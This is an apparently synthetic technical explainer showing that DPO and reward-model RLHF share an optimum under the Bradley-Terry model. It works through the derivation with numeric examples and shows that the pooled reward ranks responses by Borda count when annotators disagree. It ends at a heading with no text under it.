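# Why direct preference optimization and reward-model RLHF share an optimum, and what that optimum aggregates

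## Training on pairwise preferences: reward models, RLHF and DPO

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't yet reliably answer requests the way people want. Developers therefore train it further, partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind people pick. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses these comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model.

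RLHF and DPO use the same data and the same statistical model of choice, and in theory they have the same optimum. This leaves open whether that optimum is fair to the people whose choices went into it. Much of the vocabulary for discussing fairness here comes from voting theory.

### The preference record

A preference record consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a choice between them. Papers usually write it (x, y_w, y_l), with w for the winner and l for the loser. One record might hold a request to summarize an article, a summary of forty words, another of two hundred, and the annotator's choice of the shorter one.

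The record doesn't include the strength of the preference or the reason for it, though interfaces often collect more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes scales of five or eight steps that run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and notes that developers still reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training a reward model. He also points out that the preferred response can be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one.

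Developers pool preference records from many annotators, and the pooled data normally don't show who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for missing information like this, which affects the choices but isn't given to the model in training. In their hypothetical case, a company builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes, so most records favor other content, and the trained assistant mentions the grant less often. Suppose that 80% of the customers are well off and that each customer chooses according to need. The pooled records comparing grant information with other content then split 80 to 20. They would split the same way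 if all the customers were alike and each had an 80% chance of preferring the other content, so without knowing who made each choice, nobody can tell from this one pair whether the customers disagree with each other or are each undecided.

The annotator can be a person or a language model, and the mathematics is the same for both. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain choices made by a strong language model.

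### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to a trained model, both methods need an assumption that ties choices to scores. They use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a number r(x, y), the reward, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ at

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the annotator picks either response with probability 0.5. The annotator picks the higher-reward response with probability 0.73 if the reward gap is 1, and 0.95 if it is 3. The gap can also be estimated from annotators' choices. If 73 of 100 annotators pick y over y′, the gap that best fits their choices is log(73/27), or about 1.

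Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities. A reward of 5 on one prompt therefore can't be compared with a reward of 5 on another, because no annotator compared responses across the two prompts.

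Ernst Zermelo used the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Chess still uses a close relative, the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Unlike a chess game, which has one result, the same pair of responses can get different judgments from two annotators, who may want different things. Applied to pooled records, the Bradley-Terry model treats all the annotators as one person whose choices are slightly inconsistent.

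### The two stages of RLHF

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this model into modern reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. The systems played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and indicated which they preferred. A tie counted half for each clip, and the researchers left out pairs that a contractor could not compare. One neural network fitted a reward to these answers while another learned to earn that reward. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for each experiment.

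In that work both processes ran at the same time. Work on language models later ran them in sequence, and Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the canonical recipe for this. Lambert counts three steps, while the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four because it includes the collection of preference data. Both lists begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. Learning from preferences then takes two stages.

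In the first, the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number per response. Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. In practice that means minimizing

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all records. If the reward model puts the winner 1 above the loser, the record adds 0.31 to the sum. If it puts the winner 1 below, the record adds 1.31. The function that does best on the pooled records is the pooled reward, r̂. For InstructGPT, the records for this stage covered some 33,000 prompts.

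The second stage changes the language model itself. Seen from reinforcement learning, the model is a policy π, which gives each response a probability for a given prompt. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r̂(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected pooled reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty, weighted by the coefficient λ, for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. Most papers write β both here and in the DPO loss, but separate letters are safer because a developer chooses the two values separately.

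To illustrate the trade-off, suppose two responses have pooled rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and λ is 1.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The best split is about 73 to 27. (The 73% matches the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of 1 only because the reference policy splits evenly between the two responses and λ is 1.) The optimum therefore shifts probability towards the response with the highest reward but does not always give that response, because beyond this split a further shift would add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. Rafailov and colleagues want the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it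 was trained on, and because a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses.

Finding this optimum is the computationally demanding part. Because text is discrete, the developer cannot simply differentiate the objective through the sampled responses. Instead, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with new responses from the updated policy.

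### The DPO loss

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues proposed to skip most of this. DPO minimizes a single loss over the same records:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

again averaged over the data. It is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] standing where the reward stood. That quantity is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy gives a response more often than the reference policy did, and negative if it does so less often.

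If β = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's relative to the reference policy, their implicit rewards differ by 0.14, which corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.53. To reach 0.73, the odds of the winner against the loser must rise by a factor of about 22,000 over the reference policy. Small changes at each word can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words.

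The DPO loss contains no separate reward model, and training involves neither reinforcement learning nor new text from the policy. The developer needs the preference records, the policy, and the reference policy's probabilities for the recorded responses. Lambert notes that these probabilities can be computed in advance in a single pass over the data. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it still has a reward, written in terms of the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states that DPO yields the same optimal policy as two-stage RLHF.

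DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory but can produce different models in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO, and its responses in summarization and short dialogue were as good or better. Even so, Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used DPO until late 2023, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 appeared, and that the breakthrough depended on a lower learning rate. He recommends that most practitioners start with methods of this type, but observes that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to win out.

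### Borda count and average reward

Training on many people's preferences combines their choices into one ranking, as an election does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes this analogy literally and describes the comparison protocol, the annotators' instructions and the set of displayed responses as ballot design. Two ways of combining preferences matter for RLHF and DPO.

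The first is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose five annotators rank three responses. Three rank A first, B second and C last, while the other two rank B first, C second and A last. A earns 6 points, B earns 7 and C earns 2. B wins, although a majority put A first, because nobody put B last.

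Preference records hold no complete rankings, only pairs, so the count needs a form that works on pairs. Draw an annotator at random, draw an opponent y′ from some distribution D over responses, and ask how probable it is that the annotator prefers y:

Borda(y) = Σ D(y′) · P(y ≻ y′), summed over the opponents y′.

In the election, if each response is equally likely to face either of the other two, A scores 0.6, B 0.7 and C 0.2. These scores are the earlier points divided by ten, the number of comparisons each response took part in. If D can draw the response itself as the opponent, that comparison counts as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the compared pairs, the pooled reward from preference training ranks responses by this score, their Borda count.

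The alternative is the average reward. Give each annotator u a personal reward function r_u, and take the mean of r_u(y) over the annotators. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, treat this as the natural target for a policy that has to serve everyone. It can disagree with the Borda count on the same five people:

- The three annotators who favor A have rewards of 20 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C; the other two have 0 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C.
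- The averages are 12 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so A comes first on average reward and B on Borda count.

The result still holds if annotators sometimes choose against their own ranking. With reward gaps this wide, people who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model follow their own ranking more than 99% of the time, and the Borda scores still round to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The Borda count and the average reward disagree because the Borda count depends only on how often a response wins, while the average also depends on by how much. If the first three annotators had a reward of 10 for A instead of 20, they would make almost exactly the same choices, but the average for A would fall to 6 and B would lead on both measures.

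Do RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when trained on the same pooled records? If so, does that policy favor the responses that win most often, the responses that people value most on average, or something else?

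## Why the two losses have the same minimizer

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum on the same records because the formula that gives the best policy for any reward can be inverted to give the reward for which a policy is best. RLHF fits a reward and then looks for the best policy, while DPO uses the inverted formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. To keep the algebra short, we fix one prompt, omit x from the notation, and assume for now that RLHF's coefficient λ equals DPO's β.

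### The best policy for a given reward

Take any reward r. The KL-regularized objective for a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))], summed over all responses y.

Since r(y) is the same number as β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the values π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) need not sum to 1, so they don't form a policy. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

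Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now π_r is a policy, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The term β log Z is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. Therefore, π_r is the unique best policy, and its score is β log Z. In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and an even reference policy, Z is 1.86 and log Z is 0.62, which matches the score of the 73 to 27 split. A policy that gives the better response 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.09 from that split, so its score is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53, as in the table.

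In words, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here is a case with three responses and β = 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |

The third row sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing by it gives the last row.

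The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite several earlier papers for it. Developers can't simply apply it to a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by using sampled responses, and it can leave out Z because Z does not depend on π. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that without a term of this kind, the estimated gradients can vary so much that training becomes unstable. Developers who use PPO therefore train another network to estimate the term, or subtract the reward of a human-written response as a rough substitute.

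### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for r gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first part is the implicit reward, and the second is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is below the original reward by log Z, which is 1.03, so the gaps between neighbors are still 1.

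Computing these gaps requires the reference policy's probabilities as well as the optimal policy's. C is 1.8 times as probable as B under the optimal policy, and the logarithm of 1.8 is only 0.59. The reference policy made B 1.5 times as probable as C, so correcting for it multiplies 1.8 by 1.5. The result is 2.7, and its logarithm is about 1, which is the gap between C and B.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only gaps. Putting the expression for r into it gives

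P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = σ( β log[π_r(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log[π_r(y′) / π_ref(y′)] ).

The term β log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining terms involve only the two responses in the record and none of the other 10^470 possible responses.

The β log Z term cancels only when the feedback compares responses to the same prompt, since Z differs between prompts, and when the choice depends only on the difference in reward. If annotators instead passed or failed each response on its own, and this was modeled as σ(r(y)), β log Z would stay in the formula and the developer would have to estimate it. Z does cancel for full rankings. Rafailov and colleagues carry out the same substitution for the Plackett-Luce model, in which an annotator ranks several responses by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, and each pick depends only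 on differences in reward.

### One loss in two sets of variables

Write L_RM(r) for the reward-model loss, L_DPO(π) for the DPO loss and r_π for the implicit reward of π. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of r:

L_DPO(π) = L_RM(r_π).

This holds for every policy that gives each response a positive probability. But it doesn't yet prove that the minimizers match. If some rewards were not the implicit reward of any policy, the reward-model loss might reach its minimum at one of them, and DPO could not represent that reward.

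Every reward is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. If π_r is the best policy for a reward r, its implicit reward is r − β log Z, which has the same loss as r because β log Z is constant for a given prompt. In the other direction, the best policy for the implicit reward of a policy π is π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) = π(y), with Z = 1.

So each policy with full support (one that gives every response a positive probability) corresponds to exactly one family of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family contains only one implicit reward. Adding a constant c to an implicit reward would multiply all the probabilities by exp(c/β), and they would no longer sum to 1 unless c were zero. DPO can therefore represent every family of rewards that a reward model could learn, using the member with Z = 1, much as developers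 of reward models often fix the constant by setting the average reward to zero.

Let r̂ be the pooled reward, the minimizer of L_RM. The optimum of RLHF's second stage is then π_r̂, and this policy also minimizes the DPO loss. If another policy had a lower DPO loss, its implicit reward would have a lower reward-model loss than r̂, which is impossible because r̂ minimizes that loss. The same argument in reverse shows that the implicit reward of a DPO minimizer is a pooled reward.

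The two losses also have matching gradients. For a single record, a DPO step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of β times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A record that the model already predicts well therefore has little effect. Rafailov and colleagues tried removing this weight and found that the language model could degenerate. This makes sense given the identity, because an update with the same weight on every record is no longer the gradient of a Bradley-Terry fit and need not converge.

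### Labels that no Bradley-Terry reward produced

Papers often conflate the claim that DPO and RLHF find the same policy with the stronger claim that they find the right one.

To show that both methods find the right policy, we must assume that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward r*. As the number of records grows, the share of annotators who prefer y to y′ approaches σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)). If the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through other responses, the fitted reward then approaches r* up to a constant, and both methods approach the optimal policy for r*. Rafailov and colleagues start their derivation from a true reward and its optimal policy.

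Proving that the two methods find the same policy does not require assuming a true reward r*, because the equation L_DPO(π) = L_RM(r_π) does not contain r*. The equation holds for each preference record, whether the labels come from one careful person, a crowd that disagrees, or random coin flips.

Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No reward function fits these votes, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

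Maximum likelihood still has an answer. For a single pair, let p be the share of votes for y over y′ and let g be the reward gap. The average loss is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g),

and its slope in g is σ(g) − p. Training therefore widens the gap while the predicted share is below the actual one and narrows it when the prediction is too high. With several pairs, the fit settles where these errors balance for each response. In the cycle, each response wins half of its votes, so if every pair is equally common the errors balance when all three rewards are equal. RLHF then has no reward to gain and only a penalty to avoid, so its optimum is the reference policy. DPO's minimizer has equal implicit rewards, which again means the reference policy. The model predicts an even split for every pair, and every pair in fact splits two to one. RLHF and DPO agree exactly on a reward that is wrong about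 every comparison.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive the same correspondence without assuming a single true reward. Each annotator has personal utilities and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, so the pooled labels need not follow any single Bradley-Terry model. Gölz et al. substitute the implicit reward into the DPO loss, obtain the reward-model loss, and then treat DPO and RLHF as one method. They add that β need not match how closely the annotators' choices follow their utilities, so a developer chooses β without having to estimate it from people.

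### Conditions for an exact match

The argument needs the following:

- Both methods use the same records with the same weights. If the developer drops close calls from the reward model's data but keeps them for DPO, the two losses are different functions.
- The reward model and the policy can represent any reward and any policy, or else their limits match exactly, so that the implicit rewards of the available policies are the available rewards up to a constant per prompt. Two real networks rarely match like this.
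- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and both methods use the same reference policy.
- A minimum exists, which can fail when the comparisons are few or one-sided, and both methods reach their optimum exactly.
- β = λ.

In theory, language models meet the requirement that every response have positive probability, because softmax never returns exactly zero. If the reference model gave some response zero probability, any policy that produced it would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. As Gölz and colleagues note, the regularized objective then excludes that response, and the rest of the argument applies to a smaller set of candidates.

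Nothing on the list requires the reference policy to be good, or to be the model that wrote the responses in the data. Rafailov and colleagues didn't have that model for one of their dialogue experiments, so they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference. The identity between the losses holds for this substitute as it would for the original. They chose the substitute to keep the reference close to the text in the data, which matters for how well training works.

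Reaching the optimum exactly is a demanding requirement. Rafailov and colleagues in effect tested it in their sentiment experiment, where the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It also outperformed a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of those of a fitted reward model. By definition, no policy can achieve more true reward at a given KL divergence than the optimum for the true reward, so this version of PPO must have stopped short of its own optimum. The experiment is therefore evidence about the optimizer, and it is consistent with the two methods having the same optimum.

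### When β and λ differ

Developers choose β and λ separately, so the two values need not match. The fitted reward r̂ is the same either way, up to its constant. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling to sum to 1", the two policies are

π_DPO ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/β) and π_RLHF ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/λ).

From the expression for DPO, exp(r̂) is proportional to (π_DPO / π_ref)^β. Putting that into the expression for RLHF gives

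π_RLHF ∝ π_ref · (π_DPO / π_ref)^(β/λ) = π_ref^(1 − β/λ) · π_DPO^(β/λ).

If λ is larger than β, RLHF's optimum is a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and DPO's optimum. If λ is smaller, it lies beyond DPO's optimum, further from the reference. For the three responses A, B and C, with β = 1 for DPO:

| λ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
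| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

The policy in the λ = 1 row is also DPO's optimum. As λ approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1. As λ grows, the policy approaches the reference. At λ = 10, A is the most probable response, at 0.46, although it has the lowest reward of the three.

All these policies lie on a single curve of expected reward against KL divergence. Comparing RLHF and DPO at equal KL divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues did, should in theory show no difference, even if β and λ are unequal. Gölz and colleagues make a related point about a version of RLHF that limits the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The optimum for a given λ also has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same or lower KL divergence, and for every limit there is a λ that gives the same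 policy. In the example, a limit of 0.32 gives the policy in the row for λ = 1.

The optimum also depends on the scale of the reward. Developers sometimes rescale the fitted reward before reinforcement learning, and dividing every reward by 2 has the same effect on the optimum as doubling λ. Two runs with β and λ both at 0.1 can therefore have different optima if one used a rescaled reward.

### When the reference policy favors the rejected response

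Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the list of conditions is incomplete. In their view, DPO and RLHF share an objective only if RLHF's optimal policy makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one in every record. Otherwise, they conclude, the methods "optimize fundamentally different objectives."

Their condition comes from the closed-form optimum. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

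log[π_r(y_w) / π_r(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] + (r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β.

If the reference policy favors the rejected response strongly enough, the optimal policy still favors it, despite its lower reward.

Suppose there are only two responses and 73% of annotators prefer y_w, a reward gap of 1. The reference policy gives y_w a probability of only 0.1, and β = λ = 1. The odds for y_w rise from 1 to 9 by a factor of e, which leaves its probability at 0.23. RLHF's optimum thus produces the response that most annotators rejected 77% of the time. This is a clear violation of the condition, so if Yang and colleagues are right, DPO should end up somewhere else. The DPO loss on these labels is easy to compute:

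| Probability of the preferred response | Implicit reward gap | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.582 |
| 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.696 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 | 1.194 |

The loss is lowest at 0.23, which is also RLHF's optimum. Continuing to an even split would raise the loss slightly above its value before training.

Yang and colleagues' proof of their claim has an error in one step. They take RLHF's optimal policy, make the preferred response in a problem pair slightly more probable relative to the rejected one, and show that the DPO loss falls. The loss does fall on records where y_w won. But under the Bradley-Terry model, which they assume, y_l wins some comparisons between the same two responses (27 in 100 here), and the loss rises on those records. At RLHF's optimum, the two effects cancel for a very small change, and the rise outweighs the fall for any larger one.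 The step also doesn't use the assumption that the reference policy favors the rejected response. If the step were valid, it would apply to every pair, and DPO and RLHF would differ even where the other half of the theorem states that they agree.

When every recorded comparison of a pair favors the same response, DPO pushes the odds of that response over the other up without limit, as Yang and colleagues describe. The reward-model loss then pushes the fitted reward gap up without limit too, and RLHF with that fitted reward does the same to the odds. The two methods differ only if DPO is trained on the one-sided labels while RLHF uses the true reward, and then they no longer have the same information.

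Yang and colleagues cover much of this in their appendices, where they grant that the substitution behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favors. In one proof, they derive the same log-odds for DPO's optimum as for RLHF's. They also acknowledge that RLHF favors the rejected response in these cases. They consider this a legitimate trade-off in RLHF, because the penalty is explicit in the objective, but a hidden failure in DPO. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favor the rejected response, though less than the reference does. RLHF's optimum lies in this space when their condition fails outright.

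So the two methods still share an optimum. The objection is to what a KL-regularized optimum can look like, and it deserves attention because a developer may well expect preference training to reverse a bad ordering in the reference policy, which neither method guarantees. Lowering both coefficients gives the preferences more weight. In the example, setting β = λ = 0.25 would raise the preferred response's probability to 0.86.

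It is hard to tell how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues estimate that the condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a popular preference dataset, with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. In their data, the reward gap divided by β averages 0.20, while the log-odds under the reference policy have a standard deviation of about 47. That average implies a typical reward gap of 0.02, at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the higher-reward response is preferred only 50.5% of the time. Unless the labels are that noisy, the rewards behind the estimate are not on the Bradley-Terry scale. This probably makes the 45.5% figure too high, but probably not by a large amount, because even a reward gap of 1 would add only 10 to log-odds with a standard deviation of about 47.

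Response length also makes the 45.5% figure harder to interpret. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, regardless of quality. Some of the 45.5% may be pairs in which annotators preferred the longer response. The reference policy can give that response a lower probability than the shorter one even if it is capable of good long answers.

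Yang and colleagues also trained from deliberately bad reference policies. They fine-tuned the Llama model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. They compared DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term to RLHF's objective that directly favors the preferred responses in the data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a baseline system, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. With the ordinary reference policy, DPO's was 25.1% and CPO's was 26.6%, although a different judge model scored that comparison. These results are good evidence that a bad reference policy harms DPO's performance and that changing the objective helps. However, none of the experiments includes an RLHF model trained from the same bad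 references, so they can't show whether RLHF would have done better.

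## What both methods learn when annotators disagree

RLHF and DPO fit the same pooled reward r̂ to the same records, regardless of which annotator made each choice. This reward tracks how often each response wins. If the developer draws both responses of a pair independently from one distribution, r̂ ranks responses by Borda count. When annotators want different things, r̂ can't be the reward of any one of them, and it usually isn't the average of their rewards either.

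### Pooled choices are averages of logistic functions

Suppose annotators come in several types. Each type u has its own reward r_u and chooses according to its own Bradley-Terry model. We again fix one prompt and omit x. If type u makes up a share w_u of the annotators, the share of pooled records in which y beats y′ approaches

P(y ≻ y′) = Σ w_u · σ(r_u(y) − r_u(y′)), summed over the types.

This is an average of logistic functions, which differs from the logistic function of the average gap. Suppose half of the annotators have a reward gap of 4 in favor of y and the other half a gap of 1 in favor of y′. The first half chooses y 98% of the time and the second half 27%, so the pooled records favor y 63% of the time. A single person with the average gap of 1.5 would choose y 82% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled records gives a gap of 0.51, about a third of the average. The logistic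 function flattens at both ends, so making a strong preference even stronger barely changes the records.

According to Shirali and colleagues, this is the step where DPO's derivation stops leading to the average reward. The log-ratios of the best policy for the average reward to the reference policy still give the average reward gap between any two responses. But the average gap doesn't determine how often the pooled annotators choose each response. The DPO loss computes that frequency from the average gap alone, which is roughly right only if the annotator types have similar gaps or all the gaps are small.

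### A mixture that fits no single reward

Each type follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the mixture need not follow one. To see why, take three responses, numbered 1 to 3, and go around them in a loop. For any reward r,

(r(1) − r(2)) + (r(2) − r(3)) + (r(3) − r(1)) = 0.

Under a Bradley-Terry model each gap is the log-odds of a choice, log(P(y ≻ y′) / P(y′ ≻ y)). The three log-odds must therefore also sum to zero. Taking exponentials turns this into a condition on products:

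P(1 ≻ 2) · P(2 ≻ 3) · P(3 ≻ 1) = P(2 ≻ 1) · P(3 ≻ 2) · P(1 ≻ 3).

If the two products differ, no single reward fits the data. Shirali and colleagues suggest checking this on two equally common types, one with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the three responses and the other with 1, 2 and 4. The pooled shares are as follows:

| | First type | Second type | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
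| 3 over 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.806 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.917 |

The left-hand product is 0.0478 and the right-hand product is 0.0491, so the mixture is not a Bradley-Terry model. This happens even though both types rank the responses in the same order and differ only in how much they like response 3.

The mismatch is small, though. The log-odds of 2 over 1 and of 3 over 2 add up to 2.42, while the log-odds of 3 over 1 are 2.40. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the sum of log-odds around a loop to measure how badly any scalar reward must misfit the preferences. If the reward gaps are mildly limited in size, they prove, the unavoidable extra loss is at least proportional to a weighted average of the squared sum. Here the sum is about 0.03, and with equally common pairs the best reward has an extra loss of less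 than 0.00001 per comparison, which a developer would hardly notice in real data. For the earlier voting cycle of three annotators, the sum is 3 log 2, or 2.08, and the extra loss is 0.057.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

When no reward fits every pair, the fit settles where the errors balance for each response, as in the voting cycle. To state this exactly, let μ(y, y′) be the probability that the developer shows annotators the pair y and y′. The slope of the loss in r(y) is the sum, over all opponents, of the predicted share of wins minus the observed share, each weighted by μ(y, y′). At the minimum every slope is zero, and so for every response y

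Σ μ(y, y′) · σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Σ μ(y, y′) · P(y ≻ y′), summed over the opponents y′.

The left side is how often y should win according to r̂, and the right side is how often it does win. The fit must match each response's total wins, though it can mispredict the win rates for individual pairs.

In the earlier election, three annotators had the ranking A, B, C and two had B, C, A. If all five always follow their own ranking and see every pair equally often, the pooled reward is 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

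| | Observed share | Share predicted by r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

All three predictions are off by 0.18, and the first has the wrong favorite. But in both columns, A's two shares add up to 1.20, B's to 1.40, and C's to 0.40.

Shirali and colleagues point out that, for a given set of compared pairs, the choices affect the likelihood only through the number of times each response wins, regardless of which responses it beats. A different group of annotators whose choices matched the right-hand column exactly would therefore produce the same r̂, even though that group would prefer B to A and the five annotators prefer A to B. Gölz and colleagues call the person whom the reward model describes a "mythical user." Here, the mythical user prefers B to A, while the annotators prefer A to B by three to two.

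### From total wins to the Borda count

Ranking responses by total wins is fair only if they face similar opponents. In a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone else, the fitted ratings rank the players in the same order as their points. If strong players mostly play each other, a player can have a high rating but few points.

Independent sampling gives every response the same field of opponents. If the developer draws both members of each pair separately from a distribution D, then μ(y, y′) is proportional to D(y) · D(y′). The factor D(y) appears in every term of the condition for y, so it cancels, and what remains is

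Σ D(y′) · σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Σ D(y′) · P(y ≻ y′) = Borda(y).

The reward of y enters the left-hand side in only one place. Define a function of a single number t,

G(t) = Σ D(y′) · σ(t − r̂(y′)),

which is the share of comparisons that a response with reward t should win against opponents from D. The condition is now

G(r̂(y)) = Borda(y).

G is the same function for every response, and it is strictly increasing because each logistic function in the sum increases with t. Therefore r̂(y) > r̂(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

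Two draws from D can produce the same response. Developers would normally discard such a pair, but the proof still holds. A response's predicted share against itself is σ(0), or one half, and the Borda count also uses one half, so we can add the missing term back to both sides.

The proof also covers DPO, since its implicit reward equals r̂ up to a constant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces the reward model with an implicit reward difference, "not with a theory of whose preferences count."

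### The published theorems

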